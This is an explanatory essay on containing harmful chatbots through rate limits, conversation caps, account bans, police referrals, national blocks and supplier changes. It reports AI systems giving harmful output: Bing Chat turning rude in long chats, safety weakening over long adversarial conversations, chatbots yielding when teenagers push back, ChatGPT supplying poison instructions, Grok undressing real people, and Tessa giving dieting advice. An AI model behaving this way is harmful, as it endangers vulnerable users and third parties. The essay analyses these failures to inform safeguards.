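A daily cap on each account can fail when abusers open more accounts. In an invented example, 1,000 people are abusing an image generator, each making 200 pictures a day, or 200,000 in total. The company caps every account at 20 pictures a day, and the total falls to 20,000. If every abuser then opens nine more accounts, the total goes back to 200,000. If only half of them do, it rises to 110,000.

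How much a cap holds back abusers depends mostly on how hard it is to open another account. An email address is free. A phone number or payment card costs a little, and needing nine more might put off someone who was only mildly interested. An illustrator who tries 60 versions of a book cover would also hit the cap. She may be less willing than abusers to break the rules by opening extra accounts, so the cap may restrict her for longer than it restricts them.

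A rate limit hardly helps when one reply is enough to do serious harm, such as a fake nude that a teenager uses to humiliate a classmate or correct instructions for poisoning someone.

### Bing Chat in February 2023

Capping the length of a conversation can prevent some bad replies if the model gets worse as the conversation grows. Microsoft tried this in February 2023, soon after it released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers.

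Some long conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot had turned strange or rude. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week of testing, reported that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies with the wrong tone. Microsoft suggested that a very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most people would never see it copy their tone this way, because that took a lot of prompting.

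On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text. Microsoft said that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Those two figures leave out conversations of moderate length. Microsoft had reported trouble from about 15 questions onwards, but the cap ended conversations at the sixth question, where Microsoft had reported no trouble. Like Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5, the cap was broader than the known problem, but Microsoft could easily raise it later.

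Testers disliked the change. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that many missed the eccentricities they thought had made the chatbot interesting. Others wanted longer conversations so that they could search more effectively. At first, ordinary searches also counted towards the daily total, so someone who searched a lot could have used up the allowance with little chatting.

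Microsoft raised the caps within a week and kept raising them. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced the first increase, Digital Trends (2023) quotes the 8 March announcement, and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) reports the June increase. The table leaves out some smaller increases.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
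| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By June the chatbot allowed conversations twice as long as those that had gone wrong in February. Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi had credited the March increase in the cap to engineers' steady progress on quality, though he gave no figures. If he was right, the cap gave the company time to fix the chatbot and then became less necessary.

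It is hard to tell how much the five-turn cap achieved, because Microsoft made another change the same day. According to Popular Science, it also stopped the chatbot from discussing itself, a subject that had produced some of the most unsettling replies. The cap probably did make it harder to use jailbreaks that need a long series of messages.

Microsoft said its internal tests would not normally have included such long conversations, and that it had opened the chatbot to testers partly to find unusual cases. But Popular Science reports that users of an earlier test version in India had posted similar complaints by November 2022.

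The waiting list limited how many people could see these faults. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) says the company kept the number of early users small so that it could discover misuse before a broader release. Microsoft also made people sign in, which discouraged abuse and helped it act against anyone who broke the rules. According to Okemwa, by June it had opened the chatbot to everyone and dropped the Microsoft account requirement. Caps and bans are easier to evade without accounts.

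### Do safeguards still weaken in long conversations?

Bing Chat used GPT-4, which is now an old model, but newer ones still have trouble with long conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested open models against users who kept pressing for harmful output. The models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, but this did not reliably predict how they behaved later. Running the long conversations with 50 different random starting points produced the same pattern, so it was probably not due to chance. The test is weaker evidence about commercial models, or about long conversations in which nobody is trying to cause trouble.

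Sometimes a model gives in because the user disagrees, and that can happen early in a conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between chatbots and teenagers. When the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. More than 80% of the chatbots showed this rise when they had no system prompt written for teenagers. Under a five-turn cap, a teenager could still write "that's not what my friend's doctor said" and get a worse answer.

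A cap on each conversation might not help someone who comes back every day, either. The paper on long conversations mentions a Belgian man who talked to a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks, and a Character.AI case that reportedly developed over several months. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) points out that psychological harm often accumulates over time. A daily cap would slow that process, but it could continue because the person could start a new conversation each morning.

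Clearing a conversation can remove signs that a user is in danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update to help ChatGPT recognise danger that emerges gradually. Suppose a woman writes in her second message that she has lost her job, in her eighth that she has given away her dog, and in her fifteenth asks how many sleeping pills are too many. Together, the three messages suggest she may be at risk of suicide. If a cap on conversation length has cleared the first two, the last may look like an ordinary question about safety. When people use a model for companionship or mental health support, a short cap could therefore do more harm than good, unless the software passes signs of danger on to the next conversation.

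### How a company bans an account

Rate limits apply to everybody, while a ban applies to one account. Software first flags suspicious messages, and an employee may then read the conversation and decide what to do. If the company bans the account, it may try to recognise the user if they return, for example by comparing email addresses, payment cards or devices. The user can appeal the ban.

Review matters because a message can look much worse than it is. If a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot how many iron tablets would kill a two-year-old, software might flag her as a poisoner. Her earlier messages may show that her son has just been found with an open bottle. An automatic ban would cut her off during the emergency, and an appeal the next day would come too late to help.

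As with filters, dangerous users are so rare that even careful reviewers will ban some harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, of whom 1,000 are seriously planning to hurt someone. Its software flags 90% of those 1,000 and 0.1% of everyone else, so the reviewers receive 900 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. If they ban 90% of the dangerous accounts and mistakenly ban 5% of the harmless ones, they ban 810 dangerous users and about 500 harmless ones, so nearly four in ten of the people they ban are harmless.

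OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it bans for organised abuse. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes one group that used ChatGPT to run a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. OpenAI believed the group had probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. OpenAI also banned an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement who was organising a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

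In August, OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts that it linked to a pro-Russian operation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). The users had got round its restrictions with VPNs, which hide a user's location. Banning a whole cluster at once is a sensible response to abusers with ten accounts each, but the company has to find the connections first. If it bans the first account immediately, it may warn the people running the others, but the abuse continues while it waits.

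A company's reports on people it caught misusing its chatbot are useful for learning how people misuse it, but they are weak evidence that bans work, because we can't tell from them how many people the company missed or how many soon came back.

### People who asked about poisons and biological weapons

On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, starting in the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step instructions that a high-school student could follow. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate". *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) states that OpenAI told the newspaper most of the questions concerned poisons. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities.

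A ban came too late for anyone who already had accurate instructions. It still had some value, because someone following instructions may get stuck and need to ask more questions. But a banned user could ask those questions elsewhere. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency that summarised the investigation, says people had made similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

It was unclear whether these users wanted to make weapons or were testing what the chatbots would say. But according to Mediafax, one user who received detailed instructions for making the poison ricin mentioned killing their parents. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers such requests to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. If Mediafax's summary is accurate, that remark should have met the standard, unless other messages showed it was a joke.

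Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. That concern has some merit, because a filter affects everyone who asks a question, whereas a ban can single out the person who asks it with bad intent. But the company learns of that intent only from the conversation, often after the model has answered. The delay may be acceptable for a fake dating advert, but bans can only supplement filters when the request concerns a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

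### The attacker's two accounts at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

The company's automated systems had flagged her conversations, which included scenarios of gun violence. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed its staff had considered telling the police. About a dozen employees debated whether to do so, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Harrison Dupré writes in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* that the human reviewers saw a credible and imminent threat and urged executives to warn the police, but the executives decided not to.

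Outsiders can't easily judge that decision, because OpenAI had shared the conversations only with the police, and only after the shooting. British Columbia is asking a court to make the company produce them, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reported the lawsuit on 22 September.

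Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after the police had announced her name. She had somehow got past the company's systems for stopping banned users from opening new accounts. British Columbia says that OpenAI held her name, email addresses and IP addresses for both accounts. If she used the same details twice, a simple comparison might have revealed the second account, though many people have the same name and a family may share one internet connection.

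Lawsuits by victims' families allege that when OpenAI closes people's accounts for dangerous behaviour, it tells them how to come back, according to AFP's *OpenAI facing 'waves' of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026). The lawsuits say they can wait out a 30-day suspension, or open a new account straight away with a different email address. If this is true, Van Rootselaar could have returned by following OpenAI's own instructions. The reports so far mention no court ruling on the allegations.

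After the shooting, OpenAI promised the Canadian government to get better at detecting banned users who return, and to prioritise finding the most dangerous. It also promised clearer rules on contacting the police and a direct contact for Canadian law enforcement. Ann O'Leary, a company vice-president, wrote that OpenAI would now refer the June account to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

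An effective ban might not have prevented the attack either. A ban limits what someone can get from the chatbot, but it doesn't make them less dangerous to the people around them. It can also leave the company knowing less about them. Reviewers could read any new threats in the first account while it was open, but once they had closed it, they had to find her again. Leaving a dangerous person's account open just to watch it would be hard to defend, because the chatbot would go on answering. This is a reason to decide whether to contact the police at the same time as deciding whether to ban.

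### When should a company tell the police?

OpenAI has described its threshold for reporting a user in slightly different words. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which calls on the company to disclose what it knew, quotes a requirement for an "imminent and credible risk". A believable plan with no date would meet the first wording but not the second, so under the second a company might not report someone who was buying a gun but had not chosen a day.

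Chatbot companies shouldn't wait until a threat is imminent to warn the police. People can plan an attack for months, and the ban in the Tumbler Ridge case came about eight months before the shooting. By the time a user names a day, the police may have only hours to act. The families argue that an early warning would have let local officials intervene. Nobody can know whether it would have, but officials would have had about eight months to try.

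There are also good reasons not to report every banned user to the police. According to Edelson's page, OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. A novelist may ask how a gunman would enter a school, and someone with unwanted violent thoughts may confide in a chatbot because no human is listening. If such people expected a visit from the police, some would stop asking for help. In the invented example above, a company that reported every user it banned would give the police the names of about 500 harmless people, who may then face a search or a lasting police record as well as losing access to the chatbot.

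Privacy was a weaker reason for silence in this case. British Columbia points out that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI actually stayed silent "because reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Even if so, thousands of possible reports would be a reason to employ more trained reviewers, who could look for a named target, access to weapons or steps already taken. They would not justify ignoring a case in which the company's own reviewers had asked for a referral.

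In the United States, no federal law requires AI companies to report users who ask how to hurt or kill people. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national reporting threshold in Canada. A legal threshold would leave less of the decision to companies, which may fear lawsuits or bad publicity. But if the law punished only failures to report, companies would have an incentive to report almost everyone they banned, including novelists who had asked about violence for a book.

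## Do national and regional blocks contain a chatbot?

A national block is meant to cut off everyone in a territory at once, whereas an account ban cuts off one user. A government can order a block without understanding the fault or identifying any users. But the model keeps answering people everywhere else, and people inside the territory can get around the block in several ways.

### Four places to block a chatbot

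The most direct way to block a chatbot in a country is to order the company that runs it to refuse all requests from there. The company controls the servers, so it can do this whichever app or website a request comes through. This depends on the company obeying, and one with no customers, staff or property in the country has less to lose and may ignore the order.

A company that obeys will usually geoblock the country. Its software looks up each user's internet address in a database that links addresses to places, and refuses users whose addresses are in that country. A VPN gets around this by passing the user's traffic through a server abroad, so that the traffic appears to come from Zurich, say, instead of Milan. The company can also check the country of a user's phone number or payment card, but that may shut out people who have moved.

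If the company won't cooperate, the government can turn to internet providers. Providers often block a site through the domain name system, the directory that software uses to turn a website's name into a numerical address. The provider's directory gives no answer for the chatbot's name, so the page doesn't load. A user can get round this without a VPN by choosing another directory in the phone's settings. Blocking the numerical address is harder to evade, but it may also block unrelated websites that share the address. Encryption usually hides which page a customer visits but not which site, so a provider can't block a single offensive Grok post without blocking all of X.

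A government can also have Apple and Google remove an app from their stores in that country. This slows the spread to new users, but the app keeps working on phones that already have it, and the website stays available.

Many blocks also miss products that other businesses have built on the same model. Suppose a country orders its internet providers to block a developer's chatbot, but a pharmacy's chatbot uses the same model through the API. A customer's internet provider sees only a connection to the pharmacy's website, because the pharmacy's server, which may be abroad, calls the model. To stop the pharmacy's chatbot from using the model, the order would have to cover the API too. If the model is open-weight, even that would not affect businesses running their own copies.

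Travellers cause smaller errors. A geoblock of Italy shuts out a French tourist in Rome but not an Italian on holiday in Paris. The tourist may still get through, because phones abroad often send their data through the home network and so appear to be in their home country. These errors matter little when an order concerns a place, but they would have mattered a great deal under the US directive on Claude Fable 5, which concerned nationality.

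### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks in spring 2023. The case began on 20 March, when a bug showed users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

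The inquiry quickly widened. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and had no way of keeping out children under 13. It also objected that some of ChatGPT's statements about people were false. Only the complaint about false statements and part of the one about children concerned what ChatGPT wrote.

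On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The article lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, and OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI itself then blocked users in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records. Internet providers did not have to act.

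After a video meeting with OpenAI's managers, the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the order suspended. The other two, a plan for checking ages and an information campaign, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023). The table merges overlapping conditions.

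| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and others how it trains on their data | Published a privacy policy and linked it to the sign-up page |
| Let people object to the use of their data | Added forms for objecting and opting out |
| Correct false personal data or, if that is impossible, delete it | Accepted requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
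| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Relied on "legitimate interest" instead |
| Add an age gate based on the age users declare | Refused under-13s, and let 13- to 17-year-olds in if they said a parent had agreed |
| Submit a plan for verifying ages by 31 May, and start on it by 30 September | Listed options in May, and chose an outside checking company, Yoti, in September |
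| Run an information campaign by 15 May, with contents agreed in advance | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without prior agreement |

The model's false statements are closest to the kind of failure that containment is meant to limit, and OpenAI conceded least on them. It could accept complaints about false statements but could not yet reliably correct the model. The age gate was also weak because it relied on users to give their real age.

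The Garante had more trouble with the conditions due after ChatGPT's return. On 18 May it strongly objected that OpenAI had launched the campaign without consulting it. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, and in June the Garante called the planned newspaper and television work below expectations.

The inquiry ended in November 2024 with a fine of €15 million and an order to run another public campaign. OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma, which suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). On 18 March 2026 the court annulled both the fine and the campaign order (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026) reports. The court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, according to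 PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), so the case produced no ruling on whether the Garante's original complaints were right.

### What the block did to Italian programmers

Because the block was sudden and covered one country, economists could use it to study what people lose without ChatGPT. They used records from GitHub, the code-sharing site, to compare the change in Italian programmers' activity with the change among programmers in neighbouring countries over the same days. They assumed that, without the block, activity would have changed in the same way in both groups.

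*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the block began, then returned to normal. Output here means "releases", finished versions of software that others can download, and the figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On a given day, about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about a tenth to one of about nine-tenths. These users' total activity on the site did not clearly change, and neither did the output of users who listed no organisation.

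A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They used data on more than four times as many programmers and no longer found a significant overall effect on output. Italians did close fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. For two days, the chance that a less experienced user produced any output on a given day rose by roughly 10%. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't spot, but acknowledge that it might have been distracting them instead.

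*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) disagrees, arguing that four days are too few because software projects run through longer cycles of design, coding and testing. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4% over the whole block. When ChatGPT came back, reviews and discussions of other people's work increased by 9.6%. Novices lost the most output, the opposite of the 2024 result.

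| Study | Programmers | Compared with | Period | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,200 | Austria, France | First two business days | Releases down by about half among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four days before and four after | None overall; a small rise among less experienced users |
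| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Down 6.4% |

The estimate from Bonabi and colleagues is probably the best guide to a block that lasts for weeks, since the other two covered periods too short to detect a slow loss. But over a longer period, anything else that affected Italian programmers that month would also count as an effect of the block. None of the three results can tell us much about how a block would affect programmers today, because they now rely on far more capable models, and in 2023 GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout the block.

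Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs of evasion in both papers. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. The rise faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week. Tor is a network that hides a user's location. The number of Italians using its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 9%, while use of the ordinary ones barely changed.

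The share of users who got round the block is unknown, because a search for a VPN does not prove that someone installed one, and nobody had daily figures for actual VPN use. But if Bonabi and colleagues are right about the lost output, many programmers did go without ChatGPT, even though they should find it easier than most people to set up a VPN.

### The blocks on DeepSeek and Grok

On 30 January 2025 the Garante tried its 2023 approach on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and ordered the companies behind it to stop processing Italians' data. The companies had already told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In 2023 OpenAI had offered to cooperate within days, but the Garante had little leverage over DeepSeek.

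South Korea had more success with a narrower measure, which stopped only new downloads of DeepSeek's app. The app was removed from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February 2025 while the company worked with the country's privacy regulator, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). People who already had the app or used the website could continue, but the regulator asked them not to enter personal information, as The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports.

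DeepSeek's app became available to download again in South Korea on 28 April 2025. Four days earlier, the regulator had announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission after its Korean launch in January, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and let users refuse the transfer of their data to certain companies in China and the United States. It accepted only some of the regulator's recommendations (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). The regulator said the company was free to return once it had at least partly followed them (The Sun Malaysia, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*).

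These two measures concerned where users' data went, so embedded copies of the model are less of a problem. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and a Korean company that runs one on its own servers sends no user data to China. If the complaint had been that the model gave dangerous medical advice, each copy would have been another source of it.

Turkey's order against Grok was much narrower. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara ordered a block on particular Grok content after the chatbot posted insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others. Internet providers can't block single posts on an encrypted site, so such an order depends on X to hide them. The order also came just after xAI had switched off Grok's replies on X because of the "MechaHitler" posts, so the court probably didn't cause any improvement that Turkish users noticed that week.

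In January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok as a whole, because of the sexualised pictures of real people described earlier. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines within a week. All three left X open, although Grok also answers there.

| Block | What it covered | How long | What the company conceded | Was the concession checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The chatbot, for people connecting from Italy | About four weeks | Most of the nine conditions | Partly, and mostly after the return |
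| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Processing of Italians' data | No end date set | Nothing at the time of the order | Nothing to check |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | New downloads of the app | 72 days | A new privacy policy and a choice about data transfers | The regulator had inspected the service, but accepted partial compliance |
| Grok in Turkey, 2025 | Particular content | No end date set | No clear concession to Turkey | Nothing to check |
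| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | The chatbot | 22 days | Steps against misuse, set out in a letter from X | No test results made public |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | The chatbot | 12 days | Additional safeguards | No test results made public |
| Grok in the Philippines, 2026 | The chatbot | 5 days | A promise to remove certain tools | No test results made public |

The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, two days after X announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing. The government had reason to distrust the announcement, since Reuters reporters were still getting such pictures that day. It then lifted the block on 21 January in return for another promise. When the reporters tried again a week later, Grok still complied with most of their requests. Users in Manila might have seen different results, but the government could have run the same kind of test in an afternoon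 before restoring access.

### Pictures that are illegal in one country

In its announcement of 14 January, X also promised its own geoblock, which would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing where the law forbids such pictures.

Keeping a list of such countries is hard because the law differs from place to place and was changing that year. On 12 January the British government said it would bring a law against creating intimate images of people without their consent into force that week. In April, Canadian members of parliament were still amending a bill to cover AI-made pictures of people who are "nearly nude". They voted down a proposal to cover other humiliating pictures, such as one of a woman with blood or bruises added. X could leave such a picture available in a country whose law doesn't cover it without breaking its own rule.

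The more serious weakness is that the block depends on where the requester is, not where the person in the picture is. A man in a country without the block can take a photograph of a woman in Manchester, have Grok undress her and post the result where her colleagues can see it. Even if X hid the picture from viewers in Britain, he could email it to them. To protect her, X would have to refuse the request wherever it came from. X did announce a worldwide rule of this kind for pictures that the Grok account edits on X, so that part of the announcement mattered more than the geoblock.

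### The European Commission's power over models

The European Union can act for 27 countries at once. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. In product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall retrieves or disables what customers already have. A recall of an open-weight model could reach only the copies whose owners cooperated.

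The Commission may also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a Union-wide danger. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts for such an evaluation and to request access to the model, including through the API or the source code. Before making any request, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Commission can make any commitments the developer offers in those talks legally binding. Italy and South Korea had no comparable step when they let chatbots return on the basis of promises.

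The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the procedure looks too slow for the first hours of an emergency, especially if the Commission wants an evaluation first. The power to make such requests has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 93*, a copy of the provision on a website about the law. It was therefore not available in January, when French ministers responded to Grok's pictures by going to prosecutors and to regulators under another law. No such request appears to have become public since the power took effect.

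### Whether a block reduces harm at home

No study has measured the harm a chatbot does in a country before, during and after a block. The Italian research measured programmers' work and searches for VPNs, but not false statements or leaked data. Any conclusions therefore rest on how the blocks operate and who the victims are.

A block protects people most when the chatbot endangers its own users. If people in Italy can't open ChatGPT, they can't type private details into it, and a 12-year-old can't get an unsuitable answer from it. Some people will get around the block with a VPN, which reduces this benefit, but many won't bother. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek protected people much less, because it only kept new users from joining and left existing users exposed.

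When a chatbot harms people other than its users, some of the harm comes from users abroad, whom a national block doesn't reach. Suppose users inside a country make 800 fake nudes of local women a day, and users abroad make another 200. A block that stops 70% of the domestic requests prevents 560 pictures and leaves 440, a reduction of 56%. For a well-known actress, most of the pictures may come from abroad, and the block would hardly help her. Similarly, while ChatGPT was blocked in Italy in April 2023, a user in Paris could still have received a false claim from it that an Italian judge took bribes.

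A block that reduced domestic requests might also have slowed the trend itself, which these numbers don't measure. Grok's pictures appeared in public replies, where one request prompted others to try the same. Nobody has tested for this effect in any of the three countries.

### Whether a block is good bargaining pressure

Italy's case is the best evidence that a national block can pressure a company into changing its chatbot. OpenAI reported meeting seven demands within 17 days of receiving them, and it offered users throughout Europe the form for objecting to the use of their data. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had set specific demands and deadlines, and OpenAI wanted the Italian market back. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is available again in Italy* (2023) mentions that the dispute also led European data protection authorities to set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, so OpenAI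 had reason to fear that other countries would follow.

The pressure on OpenAI fell once the service was back. OpenAI met the first seven conditions, at least formally, while Italians were still blocked, but it mishandled the information campaign, which was due afterwards. The Garante could have reimposed the block, but cutting off users a second time over newspaper notices would have looked excessive. A regulator should therefore get the concessions it cares about most before it lifts a block, and test them if it can.

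It is much harder to say what the blocks of Grok achieved. X tightened its rules four days after Indonesia acted and three days after Malaysia did. But by then it had also faced a threat from the British prime minister to ban X, an investigation by the British regulator Ofcom, complaints to French prosecutors and, on the same day as its announcement, an investigation by California's attorney general. Britain and California had more power over the company, and it had introduced its paywall on 9 January, before any of the three blocks. Indonesia and Malaysia probably added to the pressure. The Philippines more plausibly won a concession of its own, a promise to remove certain tools, but getting the chatbot to refuse reliably proved harder.

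DeepSeek's answer to Italy shows the limits of this kind of pressure. A company that earns little in a country and does not accept its law loses almost nothing by staying away.

### Free expression

Blocking a chatbot also stops people from using it lawfully. Italian programmers lost a tool that most had used without harming anyone, and the blocks on Grok stopped written answers as well as pictures. Critics fear that governments will use a real fault as an excuse to restrict speech. When Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, refused to rule out banning X, Elon Musk accused his government of wanting "any excuse for censorship".

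The regulators reply that the chatbots were violating other people's rights. Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's communications minister, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. The Philippine authorities relied on laws against child pornography and cybercrime. The Garante was defending, among others, people whose data OpenAI had collected even though they had never used ChatGPT.

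This reply is strong for Grok's pictures. A woman whom strangers undress in publicly posted images may stop posting altogether, so the fault was restricting expression. The three countries blocked far more than the image tool, which is a fair objection, but an internet provider can't switch off one function of a chatbot. Only xAI could do that, and it had left the tool running for paying users. A block of a few days was defensible, provided that the governments ended it once the tool was safe.

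The reply is weak for Turkey, where insulting the president is a crime. The court blocked only certain content, which disturbed other users less than any of the full blocks did, but that doesn't show it had a good reason to block it. The hidden posts included insults to the country's most powerful politician, and people in a democracy need to be free to mock him, even if a machine wrote the joke.

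Courts are the usual protection against a block imposed for a bad reason, but they are slow. The Garante's decision of April 2023 gave OpenAI, as a foreign company, 60 days to challenge it, and ChatGPT was back in Italy after 17 days.

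## What can a business do when the failing model belongs to a supplier?

When a state blocks a chatbot, or a developer withdraws its model, businesses that built products on that model still have customers asking questions. Most of these businesses rent the model. A pharmacy chain that does so, for example, controls only its prompt, leaflets, own filters, choice of model snapshot, chat window and staff. It cannot change the weights, the supplier's filters or the date on which the supplier retires a snapshot.

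Once the pharmacy has stopped the wrong doses, it needs to find out whether the fault is in its own material or in the model. The software should have saved everything it sent to the model, including the prompt and any leaflet, because the customer's question alone isn't enough to tell. If the leaflet is right, an engineer can send the same text twenty times to the current snapshot and twenty times to an earlier one. If only the current snapshot makes the mistake, the supplier's update is probably the cause. If both make it, the engineer can repeat the test without the latest additions to the prompt.

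| Where the fault is | Example | What the pharmacy can do at once | Who can fix it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its documents | An outdated leaflet | Remove or replace the leaflet | The pharmacy |
| Its prompt | An order to be brief, which makes the model omit warnings | Restore the earlier prompt | The pharmacy |
| The supplier's model | The model misreads a correct leaflet | Call an earlier snapshot, or send dose questions to staff | Usually the supplier |
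| The supplier's filter | The filter refuses ordinary questions about painkillers | Send refused questions to staff and complain to the supplier | The supplier |

Sometimes the supplier's model and the business's prompts are a poor match, and the business can fix the problem by rewriting the prompts. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe such a case at their company, Tursio, whose software turns plain questions into database searches. Tursio's prompts passed every test with OpenAI's GPT-4-32k but only 98% with GPT-4.1, which followed instructions more literally. When asked how something had changed "over time", for instance, GPT-4.1 could leave the results unsorted. Without access to the model's weights, Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and examples, and all the tests passed again.

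### Three chatbots and what was left without them

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa, which researchers had designed to give only prewritten replies. The company Cass ran it for NEDA free of charge, and in 2022 added a feature that could write new replies. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat no more than 2,000 calories a day. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent screenshots.

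NEDA says that Cass never told it about the new feature, and it told Cheddar News that the arrangement had left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Cass's founder says the feature was part of the contract. Whoever is right, NEDA was offering vulnerable people a product without knowing how it worked.

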